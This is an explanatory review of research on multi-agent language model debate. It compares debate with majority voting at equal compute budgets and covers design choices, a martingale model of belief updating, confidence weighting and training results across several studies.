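# Design patterns for multi-agent large language model debate and collaboration

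## How language model agents debate and divide work

Multi-agent debate is a procedure in which several language model agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. Researchers took it up in 2023, hoping that agents would catch each other's mistakes, and have since tried it on tasks ranging from arithmetic puzzles to medical diagnosis and phishing detection. They could already use a method that takes less computation, which is to ask a model the same question several times independently and choose the most frequent answer. Whether a group of agents is worth building depends largely on whether it gives better answers than this vote.

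A language model takes in text and generates more text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It normally picks each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary computer code that writes the prompts, calls the model, handles its output and runs any tools. Debate research uses a broader definition, in which an agent is one running instance of a language model with its own instructions and its own view of the conversation. Three agents can therefore be a single model called three times with three separate transcripts. Agents see each other's answers only when the harness copies them into their prompts, so the prompts grow with every exchange and the extra tokens add to the cost.

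### The basic debate procedure

Most later designs modify a procedure that Du, Li and colleagues (2023) tested on mathematics, chess and factual questions in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Their usual setup was two rounds of debate among three agents, all running gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI has since replaced. Each agent first answers alone. It then receives the other agents' answers and reasoning, with a prompt to treat them as additional information and answer again. This exchange and revision makes up one round, which can be repeated. If the answers have not converged by the end, a vote decides the final answer.

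In an invented example, three agents calculate 7 + 6 × 5 − 4 × 3. Agent A gets 25, which is right because both multiplications come first (7 + 30 − 12). Agents B and C reach 37 − 4 × 3, then subtract before multiplying and get 99.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening answers | 25 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| After round 1 | 25 | 25 | 99 | 25 |
| After round 2 | 99 | 25 | 99 | 99 |

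In round 1, agent B's prompt contains the working of both A and C, and B switches to A's answer. A change like this, from a wrong answer to the right one, is a correction. In round 2, agent A's prompt contains a 25 from B and a 99 from C, and A switches to 99. This change, from the right answer to a wrong one, is a subversion. The group ends where it began, after nine model calls instead of three, and would have been right had it stopped one round earlier. Both kinds of change appear in the transcripts that Du and colleagues printed. In one debate an answer changes from −244 to the correct −122, and in another a correct 40 changes to 38.4.

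So a round of debate helps on balance only if corrections outnumber subversions, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, puts the bookkeeping into a formula. Suppose that before a round a share *p* of the agents hold the right answer, that a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability *c*, and that a right agent switches to a wrong one with probability *s*. The round then changes the expected share of right agents by

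(1 − *p*)*c* − *ps*,

which is negative whenever *p* is larger than *c*/(*c* + *s*). Take *c* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.1, so that the threshold is 0.75. Agents that start out 60% right gain six percentage points from the round. Agents that start out 80% right lose two, even though wrong agents still switch three times as readily as right ones. There are simply too few wrong agents left to correct. The better the agents are to begin with, the harder it is for discussion to improve on them, unless subversion becomes rarer too.

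The formula makes the strong assumption that *c* and *s* stay the same however many peers hold each answer. An agent may well behave differently when four peers all agree than when they are split. Conformity, which means adopting an answer because peers hold it and not because of their reasons, makes *c* and *s* depend on how many peers hold each answer. Corrections are also hard to measure because an agent's output is partly random, so it may change its answer on a second try even if it has read nobody else's. To tell whether the discussion caused a correction, an experimenter needs a control group of agents that answer again without seeing their peers' answers.

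Du and colleagues reported that debate produced more accurate answers than a single agent did. They also acknowledged that it required more computation and that agents sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. Neither they nor the other early debate researchers compared debate with alternative methods at equal computing budgets. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) contrasts its own design with the earlier studies on this point. The paper by Du and colleagues is now useful mainly as the origin of the debate procedure, since it is weak evidence about how current models behave in it.

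### Discussing a task and dividing it

In this literature, "collaboration" also covers dividing work, which has little in common with debate because the agents do different parts of one job instead of answering the same question. In MetaGPT, a system for writing software, one agent acts as product manager and writes a requirements document, another acts as architect and turns the document into a design, and others write and test the code. ChatDev runs a similar virtual company through phases of design, coding and testing. *Role-based Cooperation*, an entry in a catalogue of design patterns from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, includes the example of XAgent, in which a planner generates tasks, a dispatcher assigns them and tool agents carry them out.

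Debate and division of work need different baselines for a fair test. Three debaters produce three candidate answers, so researchers can compare the debate with a vote on the answers without discussion. Agents that divide work produce different things, such as a requirements document and a piece of code, so a vote can't choose between them. The natural baseline for such a team is a single agent that does the whole job with the same budget.

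In practice, there is no sharp distinction between debating and dividing work. ChatDev divides the work into phases, but two agents discuss the task within each phase, and the one receiving instructions asks for missing details before it responds. CSIRO also classifies Mixture-of-Agents as role-based cooperation, although its "proposer" agents all respond to the same query and an "aggregator" merges their answers. Voting is a good alternative to that kind of system when the answers are short enough to tally.

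Researchers also propose debate as a way for a weaker judge to supervise stronger models, which is a different purpose from helping a group of models answer correctly.

### What a designer has to choose

Du and colleagues made many design choices that could have been made differently. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies describing 151 debate systems and grouped these choices under participants, interaction and agreement. They count a system as debate only if two or more agents discuss the same task and can present opposing arguments over several rounds. This excludes single agents that criticise their own work, one-way feedback, and teams that only pass along finished pieces. The searches ended in July 2025, so the counts exclude anything published since.

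A designer first chooses which model or models the agents will run. All agents in a debate run the same model in 81.5% of the systems, while 27.8% mix models (the shares overlap because some studies try both). The designer may then give agents personas, which are roles set by instructions alone, such as "doctor" or "devil's advocate". A little over half of the systems give different agents different personas. Some agents have a job other than debating. A judge, which reads the discussion and gives the final answer, appears in 38.4% of systems, and a summariser appears in 21.9%. Only 6.0% include a verifier, which checks facts or tests code, even though reducing errors is often the stated aim of these systems.

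Interaction covers which agents read which others' messages, in what order, and in what form. When agents take turns, later agents read what earlier ones wrote, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. No agent goes first if they all write before reading each other's messages. Among the systems, 42.4% take turns and 47.0% write simultaneously, but Motger and colleagues found that researchers using turns rarely controlled for the order. The harness can pass messages on in full or in summary. In CIPHER, agents exchange numerical vectors instead of words, each averaging over the tokens the model might have produced. Its designers report gains of 0.5 to 5% over debate in ordinary language.

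Finally, systems differ in how they reach agreement. The agents decide collectively in 52.3% of systems, and a judge decides in 39.1%. Agents may decide collectively by voting, averaging numerical answers, or requiring unanimity, usually with a cap on the number of rounds so that the debate ends.

On several of these choices the systems look strikingly alike.

| Choice | Most common option | Share of systems | Alternatives in use |
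|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads whom | Everyone reads everyone | 72.2% | Rings, stars, trees, small groups |
| Whether the links change during a debate | They stay fixed | 88.7% | Dropping or adding agents and links |
| What a message contains | The full text, copied verbatim | 86.1% | Summaries, filtered messages |
| What agents can draw on | The current debate only | 94.7% | Retrieved documents, past debates |
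| How the answer emerges | Majority vote | 46.4% of the 97 with a formal rule | Unanimity, a judge's evaluation, scores |

Motger and colleagues conclude that researchers adopted this default by convention rather than by comparing it with the alternatives. The counts mostly support them. The shares of systems that use full reading and verbatim copying add up to 158%, so at least 58% must use both. But the 72.2% counted as "everyone reads everyone" includes every two-agent debate, so part of that figure reflects small groups rather than a decision about who should read whom. Voting is also less of a default than the rest. It is the most common way to finish, but even among systems with a formal rule, just under half use it.

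Most researchers never tested the default, in which every agent reads every other agent's messages. That does not show it is worse than the alternatives, and existing comparisons have mixed results. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran groups of five agents on seven benchmarks and varied who read whom. After two rounds, agents running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, averaged 73.8% accuracy when everyone read everyone and 73.3% when each read only some of the others. With Llama3.1-8B, the averages were 69.3% and 69.9%. Routing all answers through one central agent was much worse, at 65.5% with Qwen and 60.9% with Llama. On this evidence, the default loses little or no accuracy compared with sparser reading, but it uses more tokens because agents read messages they don't need.

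More importantly, unexamined defaults make results hard to compare. A debate system involves roughly a dozen such decisions. If a team changes the personas and also changes the message format and final vote without mentioning it, nobody can tell which change affected the score.

### What makes a pattern testable

A design pattern is a named solution to a recurring problem, documented for other engineers to reuse. CSIRO's *Debate-based Cooperation* describes debate as such a pattern. Agents generate their own responses, send them to each other for verification, and continue until they reach consensus or a preset number of rounds. The listed benefits include adaptability, explainability and "critical thinking", and the drawbacks include overhead. The description is a fine introduction, but it gives an engineer little help in deciding whether to use debate. It doesn't specify how many agents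 there should be or whether they share a memory, and it doesn't include an alternative to compare the benefits against.

A pattern can be tested once its author states a rule precise enough for two teams to build the same system from it, names the failure the rule should prevent, and chooses a baseline to beat. For basic debate, the rule might be that three agents running the same model answer separately, read each other's full answers, revise once and vote. This should remove mistakes that one agent makes and another exposes. The baseline is a vote among independent answers that together use as much computation as the debate. Naming the failure helps researchers check why a rule improves accuracy. Suppose a rule requires one agent to object, to prevent premature consensus (agreement before the group has considered the available evidence or objections). If accuracy rises but the group settles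 on wrong answers just as early as before, something other than the rule's stated mechanism produced the gain. Van Duijn and colleagues list some possible causes: better prompts introduced with the roles, the coordination protocol, or the extra computation that several agents use.

The measured benefit of debate can depend heavily on what it is compared with, as a small experiment by Oriol, Motger and colleagues (2025) shows. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies to Enhance Requirements Engineering with Large Language Models*, they had GPT-4o sort 621 software requirements into functional ones (what a system does) and non-functional ones (how well it must do it). A single agent scored 0.726 on F1, a measure that combines how many of the labels are right with how many of the true cases the model finds. Two debaters, one arguing for each label, and a judge to decide between them scored 0.835 with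 no exchange between the debaters and 0.841 after one exchange. About 95% of the improvement over the single agent was therefore present without any exchange. The cost rose from €0.43 for the single agent to €6.98 for the debaters and judge without the exchange, and roughly doubled again with it.

A simpler alternative to debate is majority voting, which takes the most frequent of several independent answers with no discussion. The winning answer needs more votes than any other, but not more than half. When all the answers come from one model, the method is called self-consistency, and its inventors reported that it raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points. Choi and colleagues treat majority voting as debate with zero rounds, since it is equivalent to taking the final vote of a basic debate before the agents read each other's answers.

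Voting works because scattered mistakes rarely produce a majority for the same wrong answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each agent is independently right with probability 0.7. A majority vote among three agents is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 0.78, and a vote among nine with probability about 0.90. Real gains are smaller because answers from one model are not independent; the model tends to repeat its mistakes. Voting lowers accuracy when each agent is more likely to be wrong than right. If each is right with probability 0.4, a vote among three is right with probability of only about 0.35.

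The jump from 0.78 to 0.90 shows why the size of the vote matters. Three agents that each answer once and revise twice call the model nine times. Comparing their result with a vote among three answers credits the discussion with any gain that six more answers would have brought anyway. An equal-compute comparison removes this advantage by giving the debate and the vote the same number of samples or tokens.

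Samples and tokens do not give the same budget, however, because debaters read as well as write. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out the exchange rate. Let *K* agents each answer *T* times, counting the opening answer, and let each later call include the other agents' latest messages. Every call costs as much as one independent sample, which gives *KT* samples. On top of that, each of the *K* agents reads *K* − 1 messages on each of *T* − 1 occasions. If *r* is the share of a sample's tokens that belongs to the answer and not to the prompt, the whole debate costs as much as

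*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

independent samples. For three agents that answer and revise once, this comes to 6 + 6*r*. If the question is about as long as the answer, *r* is one half and the fair rival is a vote among nine. For the arithmetic example above, with its two revisions, the same assumption gives fifteen. If the harness keeps pasting in the entire history instead of the latest messages, the cost grows with the square of *T*. In an experiment of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own, five agents that each answered three times made 15 calls but used as many tokens as about 22 independent samples.

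A debate and the baseline it is compared with can differ in monetary cost, waiting time, hidden reasoning and calls to outside tools as well as in tokens, and no experiment can equalise all of these at once. Waiting time tends to favour voting, because its samples can all run in parallel while each round of a debate has to wait for the one before. An exact match is often unnecessary, however. A debate's advantage over a baseline shows a gain only if the baseline used at least as many resources. A baseline that performs equally well without using more resources than the debate is enough to rule a gain out.

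A comparison that gives debate more computation than voting can still be informative if debate fails to win. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares three agents debating for three rounds with a vote among nine samples. Both methods produce nine answers, but the debaters use more computation because they have more to read. Debate's advantage disappeared despite this extra computation, which strengthens the evidence against it. The vote tested by Choi and colleagues used even less computation, since it counted only the opening answers of their five debaters, yet it matched the full debate in most of their tests. A win for debate would have settled much less, because the debaters had used more computation.

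## Whether discussion adds anything to a vote

Choi and colleagues compared voting with debate in the same run. They took one vote on the five agents' opening answers and another on their answers after debate. The seven benchmarks covered arithmetic, school mathematics (GSM8K), medicine and formal logic (both from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam spanning 57 subjects), commonsense questions, choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag), and picking the more helpful or harmless of two chatbot replies (HH-RLHF).

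| Average accuracy over seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Best debate variant (two rounds) | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Five rounds, everyone reads everyone | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote on the opening answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

With both models, the best debate did better than the single agent but worse than the vote. Debating for five rounds was worse than stopping after two.

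Most of the vote's lead with Qwen came from the two mathematical tasks. Voters got 99% of the arithmetic questions right, compared with 76% for two-round debaters, and on GSM8K the scores were 94% and 89%. On the other five tasks, the debaters averaged 70.3% and the voters 69.1%. With Llama, the voters led by 1.4 points on those five. Outside mathematics, then, debate and voting scored about the same in these experiments, on test sets of 126 to 300 questions.

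The scores also depend on how the scoring code extracts the final answer from an agent's reasoning. Choi and colleagues told their agents to end with the answer in a fixed format. Switching to the extraction rules from the original debate experiments on GSM8K lowered the vote's score from 94.0% to 67.0% and debate's from 88.7% to 75.3%, which put debate ahead. The older rules missed some correct answers. Some of debate's early reputation may therefore come from giving agents a second chance to write an answer the code could extract.

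### The martingale theorem

To explain why discussion added so little, Choi and colleagues represent an agent's beliefs with a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The agent first draws a random set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate probabilities whose averages are proportional to given counts. It then uses those probabilities to pick an answer. Overall, the agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the counts. For example, an agent with three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one is right with probability 3/5, and this share is its belief in the right answer.

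The agent's belief changes only when it reads an answer, including when it rereads its own. Each time, it adds one to the count for that answer.

Suppose an agent has *A* counts in total and belief *p* in the right answer, so that *Ap* of its counts support the right answer. It now reads *n* answers from agents whose beliefs average *q*. Each of those agents is right with a probability equal to its own belief, so the expected number of right answers among the *n* is *nq*. The total grows by *n* whatever the answers are. The agent's expected belief after reading is therefore

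(*Ap* + *nq*) / (*A* + *n*).

If *q* equals *p*, the numerator is (*A* + *n*)*p* and the expression reduces to *p*, so on average the agent believes in the right answer as strongly as it did before. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. One example is the proportion of each colour in an urn when someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The proportion changes from draw to draw, but its expected value stays the same.

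The condition *q* = *p* holds when all agents start with the same counts and read every agent's answer, because they all add the same answers to the same counts. It can fail when agents are arranged in a line or a ring and read only their neighbours' answers, since after one round they have read different answers.

A worked example shows what happens to the vote. Five agents each start with three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one. A majority of five independent answers is right with probability

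10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683.

After every agent reads all five answers, each has ten counts, and its new belief depends on how many of those answers were right.

| Right opening answers | Probability | Each agent's new belief | Next vote is right with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.3 | 0.163 |
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.4 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.230 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.346 | 0.6 | 0.683 |
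| 4 | 0.259 | 0.7 | 0.837 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.8 | 0.942 |
| Weighted average | | 0.6 | 0.667 |

The expected belief is still 0.6, but the vote is now slightly less likely to be correct. All five agents now lean the same way, so they tend to be right or wrong together. A shift from 0.6 to 0.7 raises the chance of a correct vote by 15 percentage points, while a shift to 0.5 lowers it by 18.

The theorem is about each agent's belief, however, and the drop in the vote's accuracy is specific to this example. If the counts are reversed, so that each agent starts with two for the right answer and three for the wrong one, the vote's accuracy rises from 0.317 to 0.333, because a shared shift sometimes brings a group that would usually have been wrong to the right answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the theorem as a proof that debate cannot be more accurate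 than a majority vote in expectation, which is more than it establishes. It does follow that reading peers creates no general tendency toward the truth and removes some of the independence that makes voting work.

Choi and colleagues also proved that a vote becomes more reliable as it grows, provided that agents favour the right answer over every other. If each agent is right with probability *p* above one half, a vote among *N* independent agents is right with probability at least 1 − exp(−2*N*(*p* − ½)²). This bound is very loose for small groups. With five voters and *p* = 0.6, the bound is only 0.10, while the exact probability is 0.683. With a hundred voters at the same *p*, the bound is 0.86.

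Real agents don't keep counts, so the theorem matters only if they behave as though they did. Choi and colleagues tracked the five agents' average accuracy before any vote and described it as essentially flat from round 1 to round 5. That description fits Qwen on four of the seven tasks, where accuracy changed by about a point or less. But its accuracy fell by more than four points on arithmetic and GSM8K, and by nearly nine on formal logic.

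The flat stretch also seems to leave out the most important step, when the agents first read each other's answers. The paper numbers the opening answers as round 0, so this step has already happened by round 1. On arithmetic, a Qwen agent working alone scored 81.4%, while the debaters averaged 54.0% in round 1. A neutral process would not produce a drop that large, so it is either subversion or something the scoring code counts as subversion. The 512-token limit on responses may be one cause, because a revision cut off before its final answer leaves nothing to score.

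A more direct test gave better support. The researchers stopped a debate on formal logic, ran the next round five times from that point, and compared the average accuracy with the accuracy before that round. The difference was at most 2.3 points in all six comparisons across the two models, even though these agents read only some of their peers' responses.

The theorem assumes that agents start with equal beliefs, give every peer's answer equal weight, and ignore the arguments that come with those answers. An engineer could try to break any of these three assumptions.

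### Equal starting beliefs

A group whose agents all run one model with the same instructions satisfies this premise almost by construction. Dropping it is not enough to make debate work, however. Choi and colleagues show that when beliefs differ but everyone reads everyone, and all agents have the same total number of counts, the group's pooled belief is still a martingale. Individual agents may improve, but others get worse by the same amount. (Groups that mix models may also make less correlated errors, which would help a vote as much as a debate.)

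Zhu and colleagues kept one model and varied the opening answers instead. They sampled ten answers, then chose five that included as many distinct ones as possible. At least one of the five was right on 91% of questions with Qwen2.5-7B, up from 79%, and on 90% with Llama3.1-8B, up from 74%.

Starting with varied answers gives agents more to discuss, but it can also reduce the share of agents who hold the right answer. Suppose that ten samples contain seven right answers and three different wrong ones. If five are chosen to include all four distinct answers, only two can be right, so the share falls from 70% to 40%. This is a worse start if agents only count answers. Zhu and colleagues prove that variety helps if a debate's chance of success never falls as the number of distinct answers rises, but a sceptic would question that assumption.

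The paper's own data only weakly support the idea that debate helps more when the opening answers vary. Variety in the opening answers correlated with the benefit of ordinary debate but explained less than half a percent of the variation in that benefit. Debates that started from the varied pool scored higher than a vote on six of eight test sets with Qwen and five of eight with Llama. However, they produced about thirty answers per question, counting the ten candidates and four rounds of revision, while the vote used five.

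### Counting every answer alike

If debate is neutral because right and wrong answers influence agents equally, a designer can try to give the right ones more influence. Choi and colleagues tried this with two simple rules. Under Conformist, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the majority in the previous round. Under Follower, each agent adopts the previous majority's answer with 30% probability and otherwise revises as usual. Both rules raised the accuracy of two-round debate with Qwen from about 73% to just over 76%, which is still below the 76.9% that the plain vote achieved before any debate.

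Rules that use the vote as their guide probably can't do much better than the vote itself, because they keep discussion from changing the majority's answer whether that answer is right or wrong.

To find out how much there was to gain, the researchers also ran an oracle version that uses the answer key to lock in right answers while agents with wrong answers keep revising. Average accuracy reached 82.9% after five rounds. No real system could use this rule, and the result is a generous upper bound because some of the locked answers were lucky guesses. Retrying only the wrong answers raises accuracy even when agents are guessing. For example, single agents did no better than chance at picking between two chatbot replies, but the oracle's group scored 59.7% on that task.

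A more practical way to weight answers is by confidence. Zhu and colleagues had each agent attach a score from 0 to 10 to its answer. They proved that weighting the counts by confidence raises the expected belief in the right answer if confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones. In the example above, if each right answer adds 1.2 counts and each wrong one adds 0.8, a single round raises the expected belief from 0.6 to 0.643. The vote that follows is right with probability 0.735, compared with 0.667 for the unweighted debate and 0.683 for the unweighted vote.

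Language models tend to be confident when they are wrong, so the condition doesn't hold automatically. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained their agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of the outputs that earn a reward. The reward was higher when an agent's final answer was right and when its stated confidence matched its correctness. The trained debaters scored above the majority vote on all eight test sets with Qwen, by 0.2 to 3.9 points, and on seven of eight with Llama. Two of the sets came from benchmarks that the training had not used.

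It is less clear that the discussion caused the improvement. The agents in the vote had no such training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of discussion. If confidence is informative, an engineer can also weight the votes by it and skip the discussion. Zhu and colleagues report neither a vote among the trained agents nor a confidence-weighted vote. They also trained some agents to revise without any reward for confidence and started them from varied answers. These agents scored higher than the confidence-trained agents in five of sixteen comparisons.

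### Arguments with no weight of their own

The count model assumes that a bare "25" influences an agent reading it exactly as much as a 25 with correct working. This is the premise that people who expect debate to work are most likely to reject, because the purpose of showing agents each other's reasoning is that they might check it.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when every agent has read the same question, their messages give an ideal reader of that question no new information about the answer, because the agents derive them only from the shared prompt and randomness. The result does not cover tasks where no agent has all the facts. Language models are also far from ideal readers, and they get arithmetic problems wrong even though the question fully determines the answer. Reading a peer's working can help a model in the way that more time would. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also notes that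 the proof does not rank debate against voting.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, tested whether the reasons agents give influence their peers. They used 50 debates for each combination of two small models and two benchmarks, all with at least one right and one wrong opening answer. They held the question, the candidate answers and one agent's opening response fixed, and varied only the peer message that agent read. In the most telling test, they paired a correct explanation with a wrong one of equal length and removed every statement of the answer from both, so the agent had no stated answers to count. In all four combinations, agents still leaned more toward the right answer after reading the correct explanation than after reading the wrong one.

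The researchers also measured how much a peer's original correct response changed an agent's answer probabilities. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it had about the same effect as two short messages endorsing the right answer. On a corrected version of MMLU, it had the effect of more than three. An agent that only counted votes would give the response the same weight as one message.

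In the same experiment, agents' accuracy rose from 32.5% to 65.5% on average after three messages supporting the right answer. This shows that agents can be persuaded, but three messages supporting a wrong answer might also have swayed them. Showing that agents can tell correct explanations from incorrect ones requires comparing the effects of both.

Discrimination pays only on some questions. Zhao and colleagues define recoverable headroom as the share of questions on which at least one opening answer is right but the vote picks a wrong one. Call this share *H*, and let *V* be the share of questions that the vote gets right. On the remaining share, 1 − *V* − *H*, nobody starts with the right answer. The gain of a debate over a vote on its own opening answers is then

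*HR* + (1 − *V* − *H*)*I* − *VL*,

where *R* is the rate at which the group recovers a right answer that the vote missed, *I* is the rate at which it invents one that nobody had, and *L* is the rate at which it loses one that the vote had found. Take a group whose vote is right on 70% of questions, with 12% headroom. If it recovers half of that headroom, invents a right answer 5% of the time when none was there, and loses 5% of the answers it had, it gains 3.4 percentage points. If it loses 10% instead, the gain disappears.

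Discussion improved on a vote in some experiments but not in others. Across five benchmarks and four groups of agents, some running slightly altered copies of a model, a vote followed by a judge scored 76.5% on the opening answers and 78.3% after two rounds of debate. Because the procedure was the same both times, the gain came from the interaction and not from the judge alone. On a mathematics benchmark, however, all four groups running OLMo-3-7B finished below their opening vote, even though a minority had the right answer on 3 to 6% of questions. Discussion may not be needed to recover correct minority answers. According to *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), He and colleagues trained a cautious classifier to decide when a minority should overturn the majority, and 81.2% of its reversals were correct.

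If agents can judge arguments to some extent, training might make them better at it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add a term for this to the count model. After reading its peers, an agent also adds *m* counts from its own private critique of what it has read, placing a share *b* of them on the right answer. Repeating the earlier calculation gives a change in expected belief of

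*m*(*b* − *p*) / (*A* + *m* + *n*),

if peers' answers still count for one each. The agent improves when its critique favours the right answer more strongly than it already did. In the five-agent example, let the critique add one count and put 0.8 of it on the right answer. Belief rises by 0.2/11, from 0.6 to about 0.618.

Later rounds help less for two reasons, both visible in the formula. The total *A* keeps growing, so each new critique is a smaller part of it. The agents have also read more of the same material, so their answers have become more alike. Liu and colleagues express the effect of this similarity as an effective number of voters, *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between agents' answers. When *ρ* is 0.5, five agents are worth fewer than two independent ones.

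Their training method has a model answer a problem several times, picks two attempts that reached different answers, and rewards the model for getting the problem right after reading both. They applied it to Qwen3-8B, along with ordinary training on the same problems, and tested the result on four sets of competition-style math problems. This time the vote and the debate used the same trained model.

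| Qwen3-8B, average over four mathematics tests | Vote of five | Debate of five, one round | Larger vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 54.2% | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| Trained on its own disagreements | 56.7% | 61.6% | 65.0% |

The 4.9-point gain from debate in the second row is among the best evidence that agents can learn to benefit from discussion. The same debate slightly lowered accuracy for agents with ordinary training.

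The last column gives the score of a 32-sample vote on three of the tests and a four-sample vote on the other. The 32-sample vote beat the debate on all three. The two methods used similar numbers of tokens, because each of the five agents in the debate read four full solutions before revising, in addition to the ten answers they wrote between them. By the formula for converting reading into samples, the debate uses as many tokens as 10 + 20*r* samples, where *r* is the answer's share of a sample's tokens. Competition problems are short and their solutions long, so *r* is close to 1 and the debate uses nearly as many tokens as 30 samples. Training made the discussion useful, but it also made the model's independent answers good enough that voting among more of them worked better than debate.

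### Votes with the same budget

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* compared debates and votes at equal compute by matching them on the number of answers, which Liu and colleagues' experiment was not designed to do. It used 23 models from eleven families, with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size).

| Average over 23 models | One agent | Debate (3 agents, 3 answers each) | Vote of nine |
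|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Debate appears to improve on a single agent by four points, but it shows no improvement over nine votes. The only clear difference between debate and voting is on commonsense questions, where voting does better. The debates generated about as many tokens as the votes, but they used 3.4 times as many with input and output combined, and took 1.6 times as long.

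In this study, discussion corrected wrong answers more often than it spoiled right ones, and same-model groups overturned 43% of the wrong majorities they started with. So the agents were not simply counting votes, and the martingale theorem does not fully explain why debate failed to beat voting. Almost all of the benefit came from the first exchange of answers, and using the same computation for more votes produced just as many right answers.

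A technical error can change the result of such a comparison. In the original runs, some debate transcripts exceeded the serving software's length limit, and the software cut them without warning. Debate trailed the vote by 1.8 points until the researchers fixed this, after which the two were level.

The pattern extends beyond this one study. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected results from nine papers on multi-agent systems, including some that divide work among agents. In 123 cases, a system beat a single answer from one model and could also be compared with a stronger baseline built from several samples, such as a vote. The advantage disappeared against the stronger baseline in 53 of those cases. Across all comparisons with sampled or budget-matched baselines, the multi-agent systems scored an average of 4.2 points lower. In a separate experiment on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, debate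 scored 1.5 points lower than a vote that used the same number of tokens.

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reached the opposite conclusion on the same benchmark. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 of its questions with many numbers of agents, rounds and samples, and looked for the highest accuracy at each compute budget, up to about 20 times the compute needed for a single answer.

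| Method | Best setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | | 64.3% |
| Vote | 10 samples | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-Agents | 5 proposers, 4 layers | 71.4% |

In Mixture-of-Agents, each layer of proposers reads and merges the previous layer's answers, and a final aggregator merges the last set. Unlike debaters, the proposers receive only the latest layer's answers, so their prompts don't keep growing. In this comparison, all the proposers ran the same model. Voting was the best choice at budgets up to about three times that of a single answer. At larger budgets, voting stopped improving at around ten samples and debate at around four agents, while Mixture-of-Agents kept improving up to the largest setting tested.

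The size of these wins is uncertain. Debate's lead over voting is 13 questions in 1,000, and each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about three points. Wunderlich and colleagues also picked the best settings on the same questions they report results for. This gives methods with two settings to vary more chances at a lucky high score than voting, which has one. They answer that the methods rank in the same order across similar settings and on a second benchmark. That makes luck alone a less likely explanation for Mixture-of-Agents' lead, which is twice as large as debate's.

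It also matters that they measured compute by estimated running time on a particular set of chips. A model reads text much faster than it writes it, because it processes a whole prompt at once but generates tokens one by one. Reading peers' answers therefore adds less to their totals than it would if every token counted the same, so a debate can beat a vote given equal running time but lose to it given equal tokens. This can't explain everything, because *Beyond Symmetric Agents* matched votes to debates on written tokens alone, and the votes still did as well. The remaining difference may come from the larger model, from MMLU-Pro being harder, or from chance.

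Zhao and colleagues also found that ordinary debate beat a vote among 20 samples, by 3.2 points with Qwen3-4B and 1.9 with OLMo-3-7B. But these averages give equal weight to eight tests, five of which have only 60 questions each. Without one of those five, a test on moral scenarios where voting scored 30% and debate 50%, Qwen's margin falls to 0.8 points. Debate also used more tokens than voting, counting tokens read as well as written.

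In tests so far, voting usually does as well as debate among agents running the same model on the same budget. When debate does better, it is mostly by a few points and at budgets where voting has stopped improving. Changing the model can matter more than either method. In the tests by Wunderlich and colleagues, no arrangement of the 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 53% on MMLU-Pro, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 64.3% with a single answer.

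### From small models to current ones

Nearly all of these experiments used small open models on questions with short answers. Small models are cheap enough to run thousands of times, and they still make mistakes on standard tests, which leaves room for debate or voting to improve the results.

The few checks on stronger models also found little or no benefit from debate. Choi and colleagues repeated their comparison with Qwen2.5-32B on two benchmarks and with three GPT-4 agents on four. Voting and the best-scoring debate were within a point of each other on every benchmark. GPT-4 is now an old model. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) compared debate with a single agent, which is an easier baseline to beat than a vote. Agents that scored 82.8% on MMLU-Pro when working alone scored 82.6% in groups of seven, for nearly five times the tokens. On legal contract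 questions, the groups scored 80.2% and the single agent 83.4%.

Newer models could still behave differently in discussion. Zhao and colleagues ran the same debate with Qwen2.5-3B, whose accuracy did not drift upward after the agents interacted, and with the more recent Qwen3-4B, which improved on its opening vote and stayed ahead. The training results of Liu and colleagues also suggest that a model can acquire the ability to learn from a peer's argument. The algebra of voting and headroom applies to any model, but its rates have to be measured again for each one.

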